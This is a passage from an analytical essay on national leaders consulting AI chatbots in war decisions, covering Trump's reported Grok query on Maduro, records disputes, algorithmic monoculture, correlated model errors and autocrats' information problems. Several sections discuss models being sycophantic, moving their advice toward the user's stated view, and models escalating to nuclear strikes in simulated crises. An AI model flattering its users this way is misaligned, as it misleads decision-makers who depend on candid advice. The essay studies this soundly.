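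TIME attributes Grok's answer to one unnamed official who was present, and Trump's admiration to unnamed "officials". Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026) notes that the article included no response from the White House, Musk or Musk's AI company, xAI. A first-hand account is stronger evidence than a rumour, but the official gave this one after the prediction had apparently come true. People looking back on a prediction that seems to have succeeded tend to remember the part that proved right and forget the caveats.

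Some retellings also exaggerated the story. TechCrunch ran a headline saying that Grok had reportedly "encouraged" Trump to capture Maduro, although forecasting a celebration is different from recommending a raid. An AFP report in The Korea Times, *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), was more careful, noting that no evidence had emerged that the chatbot determined the operation.

The timing is a reason to doubt that Grok gave Trump the idea. The Independent's *Tulsi Gabbard booted from Venezuela plans* cites a Bloomberg report that the administration excluded Gabbard, its director of national intelligence, from months of planning for the capture because she had opposed American military involvement in Venezuela. The New Republic's *Tulsi Gabbard Had No Clue What Trump Was Doing in Venezuela* says the exclusion began in the summer of 2025. Vice President Vance denied that she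 was excluded. But if the planning had been under way since the summer, the idea can't have come from Grok in December. Grok may have made Trump more confident in it, as agreement did for people in several of the experiments.

### An accurate answer to one question

Grok's forecast was reasonable. Maduro claimed to have won the July 2024 election, but according to PolitiFact, the opposition's candidate received about 70% of the vote, and international observers described the election as fraudulent. Anyone who had read about that election could have predicted that many Venezuelans would be glad to see Maduro go.

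The celebrations were weaker confirmation than they seemed. In remarks that CNN (2026) broadcast the day after the capture, Trump pointed to people in Miami and elsewhere "dancing in the streets of this country". In a later letter to Trump, the House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) likewise describe those who celebrated as exiled Venezuelans in the United States. Many exiles left because of Maduro's government, so their joy is little evidence of the mood in Caracas.

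And even a perfect forecast of the public mood would have covered only one part of the decision.

| Question | Who would normally advise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Would Venezuelans welcome Maduro's fall? | Intelligence analysts, diplomats | Exiles celebrated |
| Could American forces seize him? | The military | They did |
| Who would govern afterwards? | Diplomats, intelligence analysts | Delcy Rodríguez, Maduro's vice president, with Trump's backing |
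| Was the operation lawful? | Government lawyers | Trump acted without authorisation from Congress, and the UN secretary-general feared a breach of international law |

The question of who would govern shows how an accurate answer can mislead. Grok's forecast fitted the evidence of support for the opposition. But after the raid, Trump said the opposition leader, María Corina Machado, lacked support within the country. PolitiFact cites a poll that put her approval at 72%. People who are delighted to lose a dictator may feel differently when the dictator's deputy takes over. A leader who had heard only that many Venezuelans would celebrate might expect gratitude that the actual policy was never going to produce.

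TIME reported just one question about Venezuela from a session that lasted hours, so Trump may have asked about the rest. He also had a military and an intelligence service working on the operation.

The reported verdict that Grok was ingenious is also worrying because a correct prediction of celebrations doesn't show whether a chatbot is a shrewd analyst or a flatterer. An analyst would have predicted them because Maduro was unpopular, and a flatterer because a president already firing missiles at Venezuelan boats presumably wants to hear that. A leader who thought the two equally likely before the prediction came true should still think so afterward. To learn which kind of adviser it was, the leader would need a case in which the truth was unwelcome.

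Luck can also make it look safe for a leader to rely on private AI queries. If this habit causes a serious mistake in one decision out of ten, the leader still has a 59% chance of making none in the first five. After five decisions without a serious mistake, the leader may see no need to ask anyone else.

Outsiders can't tell whether Grok was sycophantic in this case without the exact prompt and the conversation before it. The question as reported was fairly neutral, and Grok isn't obviously prone to flattery. In tests by Pradhan and colleagues, a newer version tended to argue for its own side.

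### The dispute over the records

On 28 October 2026, Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight Committees, wrote to Trump about those prompts. They argued that anything the president, White House staff or advisers type into a chatbot in the course of official duties, and any answers they receive, belong to the United States, and that the law requires the White House to preserve them. They named Grok, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, and asked for a briefing by 11 November. According to The Korea Times, the briefing was to cover Trump's use of AI, the security safeguards and whether outside companies could read the conversations.

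Raskin and Garcia objected that Trump had consulted Grok but not Congress before using force, and had relied on a technology that makes mistakes and is easy to manipulate. They also warned that unsecured chatbots could expose military secrets, and that whoever controls a chatbot can alter its answers for commercial or political ends, a greater problem when the owner is in the room. Their letter is partisan and was written days before the midterm elections. It starts from TIME's account and adds no new evidence about the conversation. As members of the House minority, they could ask for the records but not compel anyone to produce them.

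*Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions* (Kimmins, 2026) reports a White House reply that did not confirm or deny the conversation. An official told Politico, "The White House preserves all required records in accordance with the law."

"All required records" could include very little if the administration wins its dispute over the Presidential Records Act, which makes a president's official papers public property. In *AHA Files Lawsuit to Defend the Presidential Records Act*, the American Historical Association announced that it was challenging a Justice Department memorandum that declared the Act unconstitutional. CREW, a watchdog group in Washington, also sued. Its *Judge rules Trump White House must comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026) reports that on 20 May a federal judge ordered officials to follow the Act for the time being and to keep their text messages,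 including those on Signal. The case then went to an appeals court. The administration argues that papers created in the White House belong to Trump, according to Johnson (2026) in *Do Americans own the president's papers?* The appeals judges strongly challenged that argument in October, according to Hallas (2026) in *Appeals court questions Trump push to own presidential records*.

There are also practical obstacles. TIME's passage does not mention whose device or account Trump used, and if it was Musk's, the White House may have no copy to preserve. Conversations about a president's legacy could count as personal, although a question about capturing a foreign head of state plainly concerns official business. Even under the Act, the public normally cannot request presidential records until five years after a president leaves office, which would be 2034 for Trump.

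Disclosure was quicker in a less sensitive British case. In March 2025 the magazine New Scientist used a freedom of information request to obtain the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts to appear on. Because the prompts and answers were public, anyone could judge how much Kyle had relied on ChatGPT, and he seemed not to have relied on it much.

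### A general and a prime minister

Major General William Taylor, who commanded the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters at an Army conference in October 2025 that "Chat and I" had become "really close lately". Taylor talked about wanting to make better decisions at the right time and about building models that could help. Taylor named no operation that a chatbot had influenced, but the remarks alarmed people who pictured a general asking ChatGPT what to do about North Korea, and the Army later issued a clarification. The remarks are good evidence that a senior commander found the technology useful for thinking about decisions, but we can learn little from them about any particular decision.

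Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the business newspaper Dagens industri in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat, if only for a second opinion. He asked, for example, what others had done and whether "we should think the complete opposite". A spokesman said Kristersson did not enter sensitive information, but critics objected that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT.

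Asking a chatbot whether to think the opposite is a small version of devil's advocacy. It should reduce sycophancy, since the user has invited disagreement. But it may do little to change a leader's mind, because the leader knows the chatbot is objecting on request, much like the people assigned to dissent in Nemeth's experiments.

In some of the military cases in the Raskin and Garcia letter, the alleged error entered through the staff, in a report or a choice of target, so a president who had never used a chatbot could have acted on it. The letter cites the false report about a Chinese ship. It also cites a Bloomberg investigation that partly blamed "overreliance" on AI for an American strike on an Iranian school, which by Raskin and Garcia's count killed at least 123 children.

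All these cases became public because a leader disclosed them, somebody in the room talked to a reporter, or a law forced disclosure. Leaders who use chatbots privately and have discreet aides don't appear in the evidence, so nobody can use these cases to estimate how common the practice is.

### What a leader loses by asking alone

A leader's private query to an AI does little harm if the leader then holds the usual meeting with advisers. The risk is that the query replaces the meeting or leads the leader to decide before it starts. Trump's session with Grok isn't known to have replaced any meeting, and he met with his advisers before attacking Iran two months later.

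Suppose the hawkish leader in the blockade case asks a chatbot whether firing on the ships would end the blockade, receives an encouraging answer and gives the order by telephone. Most obviously, the leader misses what the departments know. The chatbot has no access to the number of missiles the fleet has left, which is secret, or to what the other side's ambassador told the foreign minister at lunch. The leader may not think to ask about either, but in a meeting the admiral might raise the missiles without being asked.

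A leader who consults a chatbot instead of human advisers also loses people who can make trouble by resigning, testifying to a legislature or writing a memoir. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance was away when President Carter and his other advisers approved the hostage rescue mission in April 1980. Vance objected on his return, obtained a second meeting, failed to persuade anyone and resigned. The mission went ahead, but Carter had to hear the case against it and accept the loss of his secretary of state.

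In *The Insiders' Game* (2024), the political scientist Elizabeth Saunders argues that presidents who are considering war bargain with a small group of elites, including legislators, generals and cabinet members, who can make a decision more politically damaging. On this view, a leader has to win advisers over as well as get information from them, and sometimes changes a plan to keep them from objecting in public. A chatbot can supply arguments, but a leader can reject them without that political risk.

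Losing that constraint could sometimes favour restraint. Saunders finds that the bargaining tends to help hawks, since a dovish president may fight, or keep fighting, partly to satisfy hawkish insiders. A dovish leader might therefore use a private adviser to develop better arguments for restraint, but would still have to face a sceptical cabinet. A hawk with a reluctant cabinet gains more, because a leader with the legal power to order a strike can skip the meeting, whereas negotiations need diplomats.

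### What a leader gains

Chatbots appeal to leaders because they offer real benefits. They answer in seconds at any hour. A leader can ask one an elementary question without looking ignorant, or consider backing down without the idea leaking to the press. Leaders can also bypass the layers of staff who shorten every paper on its way up. The commanders who never saw Central Command's red-team findings on Afghanistan and Syria might have learned of the alternatives by asking a chatbot to list the weakest assumptions in their plans.

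These advantages are partly illusory. Aides can't leak a conversation they never saw, but it may still be stored on a company's servers, which is one of the things Raskin and Garcia asked about. The model also selects what information the leader sees, just as aides do, and the leader knows far less about how it selects than about how a chief of staff does.

Tyler Jost, who led the study of presidents' meetings with their advisers, offers an explanation of why a leader would want to bypass the bureaucracy. *Bureaucracies at War* (2024) combines data on many countries with histories of decisions in China, India, Pakistan and the United States. Jost argues that the institutions that give leaders the best information also give officials the power to hurt them. When officials from different departments meet, they can correct one another's claims and produce better assessments. But officials who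 know that much can also leak, obstruct or organise against the leader. Some leaders therefore keep the bureaucracy divided or shut out, and they are more likely to blunder into wars that go badly.

If Jost is right about where good information comes from, a chatbot does little to free a leader from that trade-off, even though it provides information without giving anyone in the government more power. An integrated system is valuable because officials with private knowledge check each other's claims. A model trained on public text can't contribute to that checking unless the departments give it what they know, and then the leader depends on them again.

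Experience probably affects how well a leader handles this. In an earlier study, *No Substitute for Experience* (2017), Saunders compared George H. W. Bush and George W. Bush, who had several of the same advisers when they went to war with Iraq. Saunders argues that experienced presidents monitor their advisers better, partly because the advisers expect hard questions and prepare for them. A chatbot might help a novice think of those questions, but it could also be one more adviser that the novice can't monitor.

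### Fewer people to bypass

The United States has meanwhile been cutting its National Security Council staff, which coordinates departments by preparing meetings, circulating papers and checking that each department has had its say. The staff numbered more than 300 under President Joe Biden. Reuters reported in May 2025 that it was already less than half that size under Trump, and that people familiar with the plans expected further cuts to leave about 50.

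A small staff can work well. Brent Scowcroft ran a widely admired process for George H. W. Bush with roughly 50 policy specialists, and a large staff can compete with the departments it is meant to coordinate. What the staff does matters more than its size. In the same month as the cuts, Trump made Marco Rubio acting national security adviser while keeping him as secretary of state. Rubio thus became both an advocate and the neutral custodian that Alexander George's system of multiple advocacy requires.

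Fewer staff also means fewer people to write option papers, and AI is an obvious way to fill the gap. That is an inference, since no report shows the council replacing staff with chatbots. The Gabbard report, if true, shows that a president can narrow the advisory circle without AI. AI makes this easier, because a leader who leaves out dissenters can still get the research they would have done.

### The Taiwan workshop

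The Carnegie Endowment workshop on a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, which Chivvis and Kavanagh described in 2024, considered AI used within a meeting rather than as a substitute for one. Participants saw ways that AI could either break up groupthink or cause it. Which one happens may depend largely on when people see the AI's advice. If each adviser writes down a view first, the group can compare the AI's answer with several independent ones. If everyone sees the answer at the start, later speakers have to decide whether to contradict it.

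The second situation is worse when the leader has consulted AI privately. The leader arrives with a preference, and announcing it tends to narrow the discussion. The advisers may not know that a chatbot helped form the preference, so they can't ask what the leader asked it. The workshop participants were usefully suspicious of the system, but such suspicion depends on everyone being able to see the AI.

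The workshop can't show how often either outcome would occur, because it had no comparison group without AI and no measure of whether the group chose well. It is useful because informed participants suggested mechanisms that others can now test.

### Claude's memo on Iran

Alex de Waal used a real model for his World Peace Foundation essay on whether Trump should have consulted Claude, but hindsight could have influenced the exercise at several points.

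Telling Claude to ignore events after a cut-off date is different from using a model that has never encountered them. If Claude's training data or a web search included news of the war, it could have shaped the scenarios without appearing in the text. The choice of case is also a problem, because an essay asking whether the president should have consulted Claude is much more interesting after a war that went badly. Readers who know what happened will also notice the predictions that came true and pass over the rest. The memo gave probabilities for four scenarios, and one outcome can't show whether those probabilities were accurate.

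It was also a single memo. The models that Jensen and colleagues tested often changed their advice when asked again, so a second memo from Claude might have been milder or harsher.

A fairer test would use a crisis that is still unresolved. A researcher could request the same memo many times, seal the results, and score them once the outcome was known. Repeating this over many crises would show whether the warnings were better than simply predicting a bad outcome every time.

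Even a memo written without hindsight might have given Trump little new information. According to the Cyprus Mail, General Caine had already briefed him on the main military risks, and Trump could have put the memo aside as easily as he did the briefing.

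## Many staffs consulting the same model

A leader can ignore a single AI memo more easily than papers from the defence ministry, the foreign ministry and the intelligence service that all reach the same conclusion. Normally, such agreement should carry more weight. Suppose five staffs each judge correctly 70% of the time whether a blockading fleet will withdraw, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the leader initially considers both outcomes equally likely and all five staffs predict a withdrawal, the probability that they are right is almost 99%. If all five took the answer from one AI model that is right 70% of the time, the probability is only 70%, even though the papers might look the same.

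Monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same model, so their errors coincide. Unlike groupthink, it can occur among staffs that have never met and feel no pressure to agree.

### How many opinions five staffs are worth

Real staffs would fall somewhere between full independence and copying. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures this with a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. If n staffs give opinions and r is the average correlation between their errors, the effective number of independent opinions is

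n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Five staffs count as five when r is 0, as one when r is 1, and as 5/3.4, or about 1.5, when r is 0.6. At 0.6, adding more staffs hardly helps, because averaging their opinions cancels the mistakes that differ between staffs but not the ones they share. The count can never exceed 1/r, which is about 1.7.

### How a better tool can lead to worse decisions

Sharing a model is not always justified, even if the model is more accurate than the staffs' own work. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this for a hiring problem in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. In their setup, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

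If two firms hire with the same algorithm, the firm that picks second gets the second name on a list that may be wrong. With its own evaluator, it might spot someone the algorithm had underrated. If the algorithm is just accurate enough, a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or its own evaluator. But both firms would do better if both used their own evaluators, because a rival using a less accurate method more often leaves the best candidate behind. If the algorithm were very slightly more accurate, each firm would choose it whatever the other did, even though together they would still hire worse people than with their own evaluators.

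The losses in their examples are small. One is about 4%, and in another, with three firms, average quality falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard model of ranking errors, monoculture does no harm, and an algorithm that is much better than the evaluators is worth sharing.

The hiring model fits a crisis best when staffs divide a task, such as two intelligence agencies choosing which port each will watch. A cabinet deciding whether to open fire is more like a jury, but a shared model can make its decisions worse too. If five independent departments are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time. If all five instead followed a shared model that is right 80% of the time, each department would be right more often, but their majority would be right only 80% of the time.

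Raghavan has since argued against reading too much into such results. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that human errors are correlated too, so people who don't share a tool seldom judge independently either. They also simulated a shared algorithm that averaged every firm's separate estimate of each candidate. It hired slightly better people than the firms did using their own estimates, and both methods did better than an ordinary shared algorithm. A government could in principle pool its departments' judgments in the same way, but the departments would first have to make those judgments separately, and staffs that share an AI model are tempted to skip that work.

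Competition also limits the damage in hiring, since a firm profits from spotting people its rivals missed. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in one such market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. This is less reassuring for a war cabinet, because a department that contradicts the shared assessment may gain nothing from being right, and a government can't offset one disastrous decision with many good ones.

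### Do different models make different mistakes?

Buying models from several companies may not protect a government from monoculture, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers in two large sets of multiple-choice questions. In one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. A government that buys the best model from each supplier may therefore be buying the ones whose mistakes overlap most.

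The overlap can be greater in specialised fields. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. One likely cause is similar training. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that developers train models on overlapping data, and sometimes on text that other models wrote.

Kohli asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent models of the same accuracy. Making the models reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Panels of ten people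 counted as between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, but this comparison favours the people, because any misconception shared by most of the 100 was treated as correct.

Forecasting is closer to what a crisis staff needs. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. A correlation of 0.77 would make the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent opinions. The figure partly reflects events that nobody could foresee, since two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors. The direction of the errors may matter more, because all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If they do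 the same when asked whether an enemy will attack, staffs using models from different suppliers would all receive inflated warnings.

Spiro also looked for signs that this bias had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched. The human forecasts moved toward the models' answers, but no more than expected if people were learning the truth. The test was too small to rule out a modest influence, and Metaculus users are skilled forecasters who comfortably beat all three models.

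An average correlation can also hide the worst case, in which every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers the same mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of them, over twice the rate that the correlations between pairs predicted. That figure rests on only 17 problems, but it suggests that the Kish formula may understate the risk of the disasters a government most wants to avoid.

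Staffs also ask models for ideas, where there is no single correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared 25 models' answers to open-ended requests and found those from different models 71% to 82% similar on a computer measure of meaning. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that any two answers to the same request look similar on this measure. Of pairs that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% passed the original study's similarity threshold of 0.8. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. They also found that changing the prompt reliably produced more variety. A planner who asks three chatbots for ways to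 end a blockade may need to ask for options unlike the first few.

### What a second supplier adds

The Pentagon has already moved from one AI supplier to several. Its GenAI.mil platform ran on Google's Gemini when it reached 1.5 million daily users in June (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). Grok and ChatGPT joined the platform on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon approved ChatGPT for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*), so most of this use probably has little to do with decisions about war.

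Consulting models from different suppliers gives only limited protection against shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge the same claims. They read the judgments from the models' internal activity and counted how often both models accepted a false claim. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method of reading the judgments, that share rose slightly.

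If two models each accept a fraction p of false claims, the probability that both accept a given false claim is p² + r·p(1 − p), where r is the correlation between their errors. When p is 20%, cutting r from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers this probability from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving p to 10% while keeping r at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2%. So a government choosing a second model to check the first should usually care more about its accuracy than about who made it.

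Taking a vote is a poor way to use several models. In the Colombian test, the majority of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 random guessers would do about as well on questions with four options.

Disagreement between models is more useful. When Kohli's panel split, its majority was wrong 37% of the time, about four times as often as when it was unanimous. A staff could therefore put a question to several models and have human analysts examine the points where the answers differ. Judging by the models that Jensen and colleagues tested, answers should differ at least on escalation.

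Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect shared errors without knowing the correct answer. The staff asks two models to judge a claim and its opposite separately, for example that the enemy has more ships in the strait than a month ago, and that it does not. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. The check misses models that accept the false claim and reject the true one, so a staff can't treat passing it as reassurance.

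### Departments, allies and rivals

Departments of one government have the best protection against uniform advice because they know different things. If each gives the model its own secret information, the answers should differ for good reasons. The danger lies in what the departments leave the model to fill in. If two departments both rely on it to estimate how much pain the enemy's public will bear, their papers will contain the same guess, and each will seem to confirm the other. This would also weaken George's system of multiple advocacy, since advocates who start from the same guess are less likely to correct one another.

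Random variation in a model's answers doesn't solve the problem. Five staffs may get five different recommendations from the same model, but they all vary around the same lean. Asking again can help a staff identify that lean, but it doesn't remove it from the answers.

In a hypothetical case, three allied governments meet to decide whether to escort ships through the blockade, and each brings a staff assessment that escorts will work. With r at 0.6, the three assessments count as about 1.4 independent ones. Allies who share intelligence already share some errors. But an ally can also restrain a government by doubting its plan, and it is less likely to do so if its officials have read much the same memo. However, a common assessment might let the allies act together before the food runs out.

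Similarity could be an advantage between rivals. Adversaries in a crisis often need to settle, without discussion, on the same stopping point, such as a line on a chart that neither navy crosses. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of coordination with simple requests, such as naming a city. When matching answers earned a reward, two copies of the same model matched 72% of the time, compared with 31% for pairs of people. If two governments used the same model, each might therefore find it easier to guess where the other would stop.

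At other moments in a crisis, rivals need to act differently. If an escort and a blockading ship are on a collision course, one has to turn while the other keeps going. When Ballestero and colleagues rewarded different answers, copies of the same model still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Pairing different models reduced matching in every version of the experiment, which helped when answers had to differ but hurt when they had to agree.

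Naming a city is very different from commanding a fleet, and rivals can also exploit predictability. A government that can question a copy of its enemy's adviser could look for the largest provocation that the adviser would recommend ignoring. Identical models can still escalate against each other. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, Claude against Claude and Gemini against Gemini both reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike.

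### Sycophancy can preserve variety

Sycophancy reduces monoculture, because a model that follows its users gives different users different advice. Suppose five staffs and an AI model all make unrelated errors of the same typical size, and each staff gives the model's advice a weight of 0.4. The table shows the average squared error under the formula for agreeable advice, with a staff's own error before advice set at 1.

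| Adviser | Error of one staff | Error of the five staffs' average |
|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Candid model (s = 0) | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Model that moves halfway to the user's view (s = 0.5) | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Model that repeats the user's view (s = 1) | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The candid model nearly halves each staff's error but makes their average less accurate, because all five now share part of its mistake. The half-sycophantic model improves the average by adding a sixth opinion without outweighing the other five. Staffs could get the same result without flattery by giving the candid model half as much weight. The ranking also depends on the model's accuracy. If the model's squared error were a quarter of a staff's, the candid version would be best for the group, at 0.11 against 0.14.

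Sycophancy stops protecting against uniform advice when every staff uses the leader's wording. Suppose the hawkish leader, at 8 on the ten-point scale of force, asks all five staffs how to break the blockade before it gets stronger, and each pastes the question into the same model. The staffs favour 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. If each had asked in its own words, a model that leans toward 5 and moves halfway to the user's position would have advised 3.5, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6.5. With the leader's wording, all five receive 6.5. The leader then reads five papers influenced by the same advice, and may not notice that the wording of the question moved that advice halfway toward the leader's own position.

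Rewriting the question neutrally would remove the leader's influence, but all five staffs would then receive the model's own lean of 5. If each staff instead wrote down its view before consulting the model, the leader could at least see that their initial views ranged from 2 to 8.

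## Autocrats, flattering officials and AI as a source of bad news

Five ministries can also send matching papers because their authors all fear the same reader. Under an autocrat, an official who reports that the army isn't ready risks dismissal or prison, so everyone may tell the ruler that it is ready. An AI model can't be imprisoned, so it might bring bad news to the leaders who are least likely to get it from people.

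### How fear keeps rulers ignorant

The economist Ronald Wintrobe described a "dictator's dilemma" in which people say less of what they think as a ruler gains more power to punish them, so the ruler knows less about who is a threat. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) begins with Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania, who addressed a crowd from a balcony in December 1989. Party officials had assembled the crowd and he expected its support, but it jeered him, and he was dead within four days.

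Gehlbach and colleagues turn the dilemma into a model. A popular ruler always sees public support. An unpopular one sees it with probability q, which rises with repression because frightened people cheer. If p is the initial probability that the ruler is popular, then seeing support should change it to

p / (p + (1 − p)q).

Suppose p is 50%. If q is 20%, a cheering crowd raises the probability to 83%. If q is 90%, it rises only to 53%, so the ruler learns almost nothing.

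Ignorance doesn't always bring a ruler down. Repression also makes it easier to call out the security forces, and a very repressive ruler can do so whether or not there is a threat. In the model, the rulers who fall are moderately repressive ones who take the risk of assuming their apparent support is real. Security forces can protect a ruler from an unforeseen uprising, but not from a foreign army the ruler has underestimated.

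Rulers may also choose poor advisers deliberately. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) proposes a model in which a competent adviser can tell when the regime is vulnerable and may then hide the danger, hoping to do well under the next ruler. A less competent adviser is too unsure of the opposition's chances to risk betrayal.

Suppose a brilliant adviser spots 95% of threats to the regime but conceals 30% of those, while a mediocre one spots 70% and conceals none. The brilliant adviser warns the ruler of 66.5% of threats and the mediocre one warns of 70%, so a ruler who mainly fears a coup should prefer the mediocre one. But if the ruler asks whether a neighbour's army will fight, and neither adviser has a reason to lie, the brilliant one might be right 95% of the time and the mediocre one only 70%.

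Repression makes this worse over time. A ruler who has repressed opponents can expect harsher treatment after losing power, and so comes to value loyalty more and competence less. Egorov and Sonin call the result an "informational bubble", which even a perfectly rational ruler can create.

### Which autocrats blunder into wars

Egorov and Sonin list rulers who started or joined ruinous wars, including Tsar Nicholas II in 1914, Saddam Hussein in Kuwait and the Argentine junta in the Falklands. The list has the same weakness as Janis's list of fiascos, because it leaves out autocrats who got equally bad advice but were lucky. They also cite research that used leaders' unexpected deaths to isolate the effect of individual rulers. It found the greatest harm under unconstrained autocrats, but it studied economic growth, which is very different from crisis decisions.

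In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), the political scientist Jessica Weeks sorted autocracies by whether other members of the elite could punish the ruler. Civilian rulers who answered to a party elite were roughly as cautious about going to war as democratic leaders. Rulers who answered to nobody started more conflicts and were more likely to lose the wars they started. Tyler Jost's work on divided bureaucracies is consistent with these findings. Whether a country is an autocracy therefore probably matters less than whether anyone near the ruler can safely object.

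### What Putin heard about Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is the usual modern example of an autocrat misled by flatterers. Some of that account is well documented.

On 21 February 2022, three days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russian television broadcast a meeting of the country's Security Council. President Vladimir Putin called on officials one by one to say whether Russia should recognise two breakaway Ukrainian regions as independent. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, stammered and said he supported making them part of Russia. Putin replied that they were not discussing that. Nobody opposed recognition. The broadcast shows how officials behaved on camera, but they may have spoken differently in private weeks earlier.

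Mikhail Khodaryonok, a retired colonel who had served on the General Staff, also warned in a Russian military weekly that month that Ukrainians would not welcome the Russian army and that a quick victory was unlikely. Yet Russia invaded a country of about 40 million people with fewer than 200,000 troops, which suggests its planners expected Ukraine to collapse quickly.

The rest is mostly inference. It is plausible that intelligence officers told Putin what he wanted to hear and that he believed them, but Egorov and Sonin call the evidence for a botched process "anecdotal". They rely partly on newspaper investigations, including one in the Washington Post that blamed "hubris and isolation". They also say that Putin ignored public and private expert advice unless it fully supported the war. If that is right, some bad news did reach him, and he would probably have ignored more honest intelligence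 reports too.

A wrong forecast also doesn't prove that the forecaster was afraid. The head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency told senators in March 2022 that he too had wrongly doubted Ukraine's will to fight, and he had no reason to please Putin. Rogov (2022) argues in *Erroneous predictions* that the idea of "Putin's war" is a convenient pretence rather than an explanation. If much of the Russian elite shared Putin's assumptions, a frank adviser might have given him the same bad advice.

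### An adviser with nothing to gain from a coup

The best argument for AI as an honest source of bad news follows from Egorov and Sonin's theory that rulers avoid competent people because such people might do well under a successor. An AI model has no such prospects, so a ruler could use a competent one without risking betrayal. A discussion published by the political scientist Rory Truex makes a similar point about surveillance, where a government could use a machine instead of relying on people whose incentives differ from its own.

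A model can also read the original reports. Suppose none of an army's 50 brigades is ready for war, and each commander has a one-in-ten chance of admitting it, so about five do. If staff officers soften those five reports on the way up, the ruler reads that all 50 brigades are ready. A model with access to the originals would find the five admissions. If inspectors had also visited a few brigades and estimated that only one in ten unready ones admits it, the ruler could infer that nearly all the others were lying. Reading the originals helps only when some were honest and officials altered them later, so the model would find nothing if all 50 commanders lied.

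A ruler who no longer has to trust a chief of intelligence has to trust the engineers who run the AI system instead. They decide which reports it receives, write its instructions and can change its answers. They have careers to protect, and they could also do well under a successor. If the ruler blames them for bad news about the war, they probably won't keep a model that produces it.

### Garbage from frightened people

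*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022), published in *Foreign Affairs*, argued that AI would make autocrats more deluded. A ruler's ideology influences what officials measure and what an AI system counts as success, so the system's results confirm the ideology. For example, a system trained on arrest records to identify dissidents will flag the groups that the police already distrust, leading to more arrests that seem to justify the distrust. In a democracy, those groups can protest and journalists can investigate, but in an autocracy the officials who might notice the error often believe it themselves.

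The essay appeared shortly before ChatGPT and concerned systems that classify and predict. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) described the essay's arguments as "plausibility claims" and reported a test by Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student. Yang used 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and a model that a Chinese company used to score how politically sensitive posts were. Because people censored themselves, the data contained too few examples of what they might say in a crisis, and AI trained on it was bad at recognising dangerous posts. Adding more censored data barely helped, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which China's censors did not control, improved accuracy significantly.

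Yang measured how well AI could censor, which is a very different task from advising a ruler about war. But an AI adviser would face the same gap if nobody had written down what was wrong with the army. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, a later contribution to the debate, adds that any system that predicts threats needs a threshold for raising the alarm. A lower threshold catches more real threats but also produces more false alarms. AI can't choose the threshold for the ruler, and an engineer whose first alarm proves false has a good reason to raise it.

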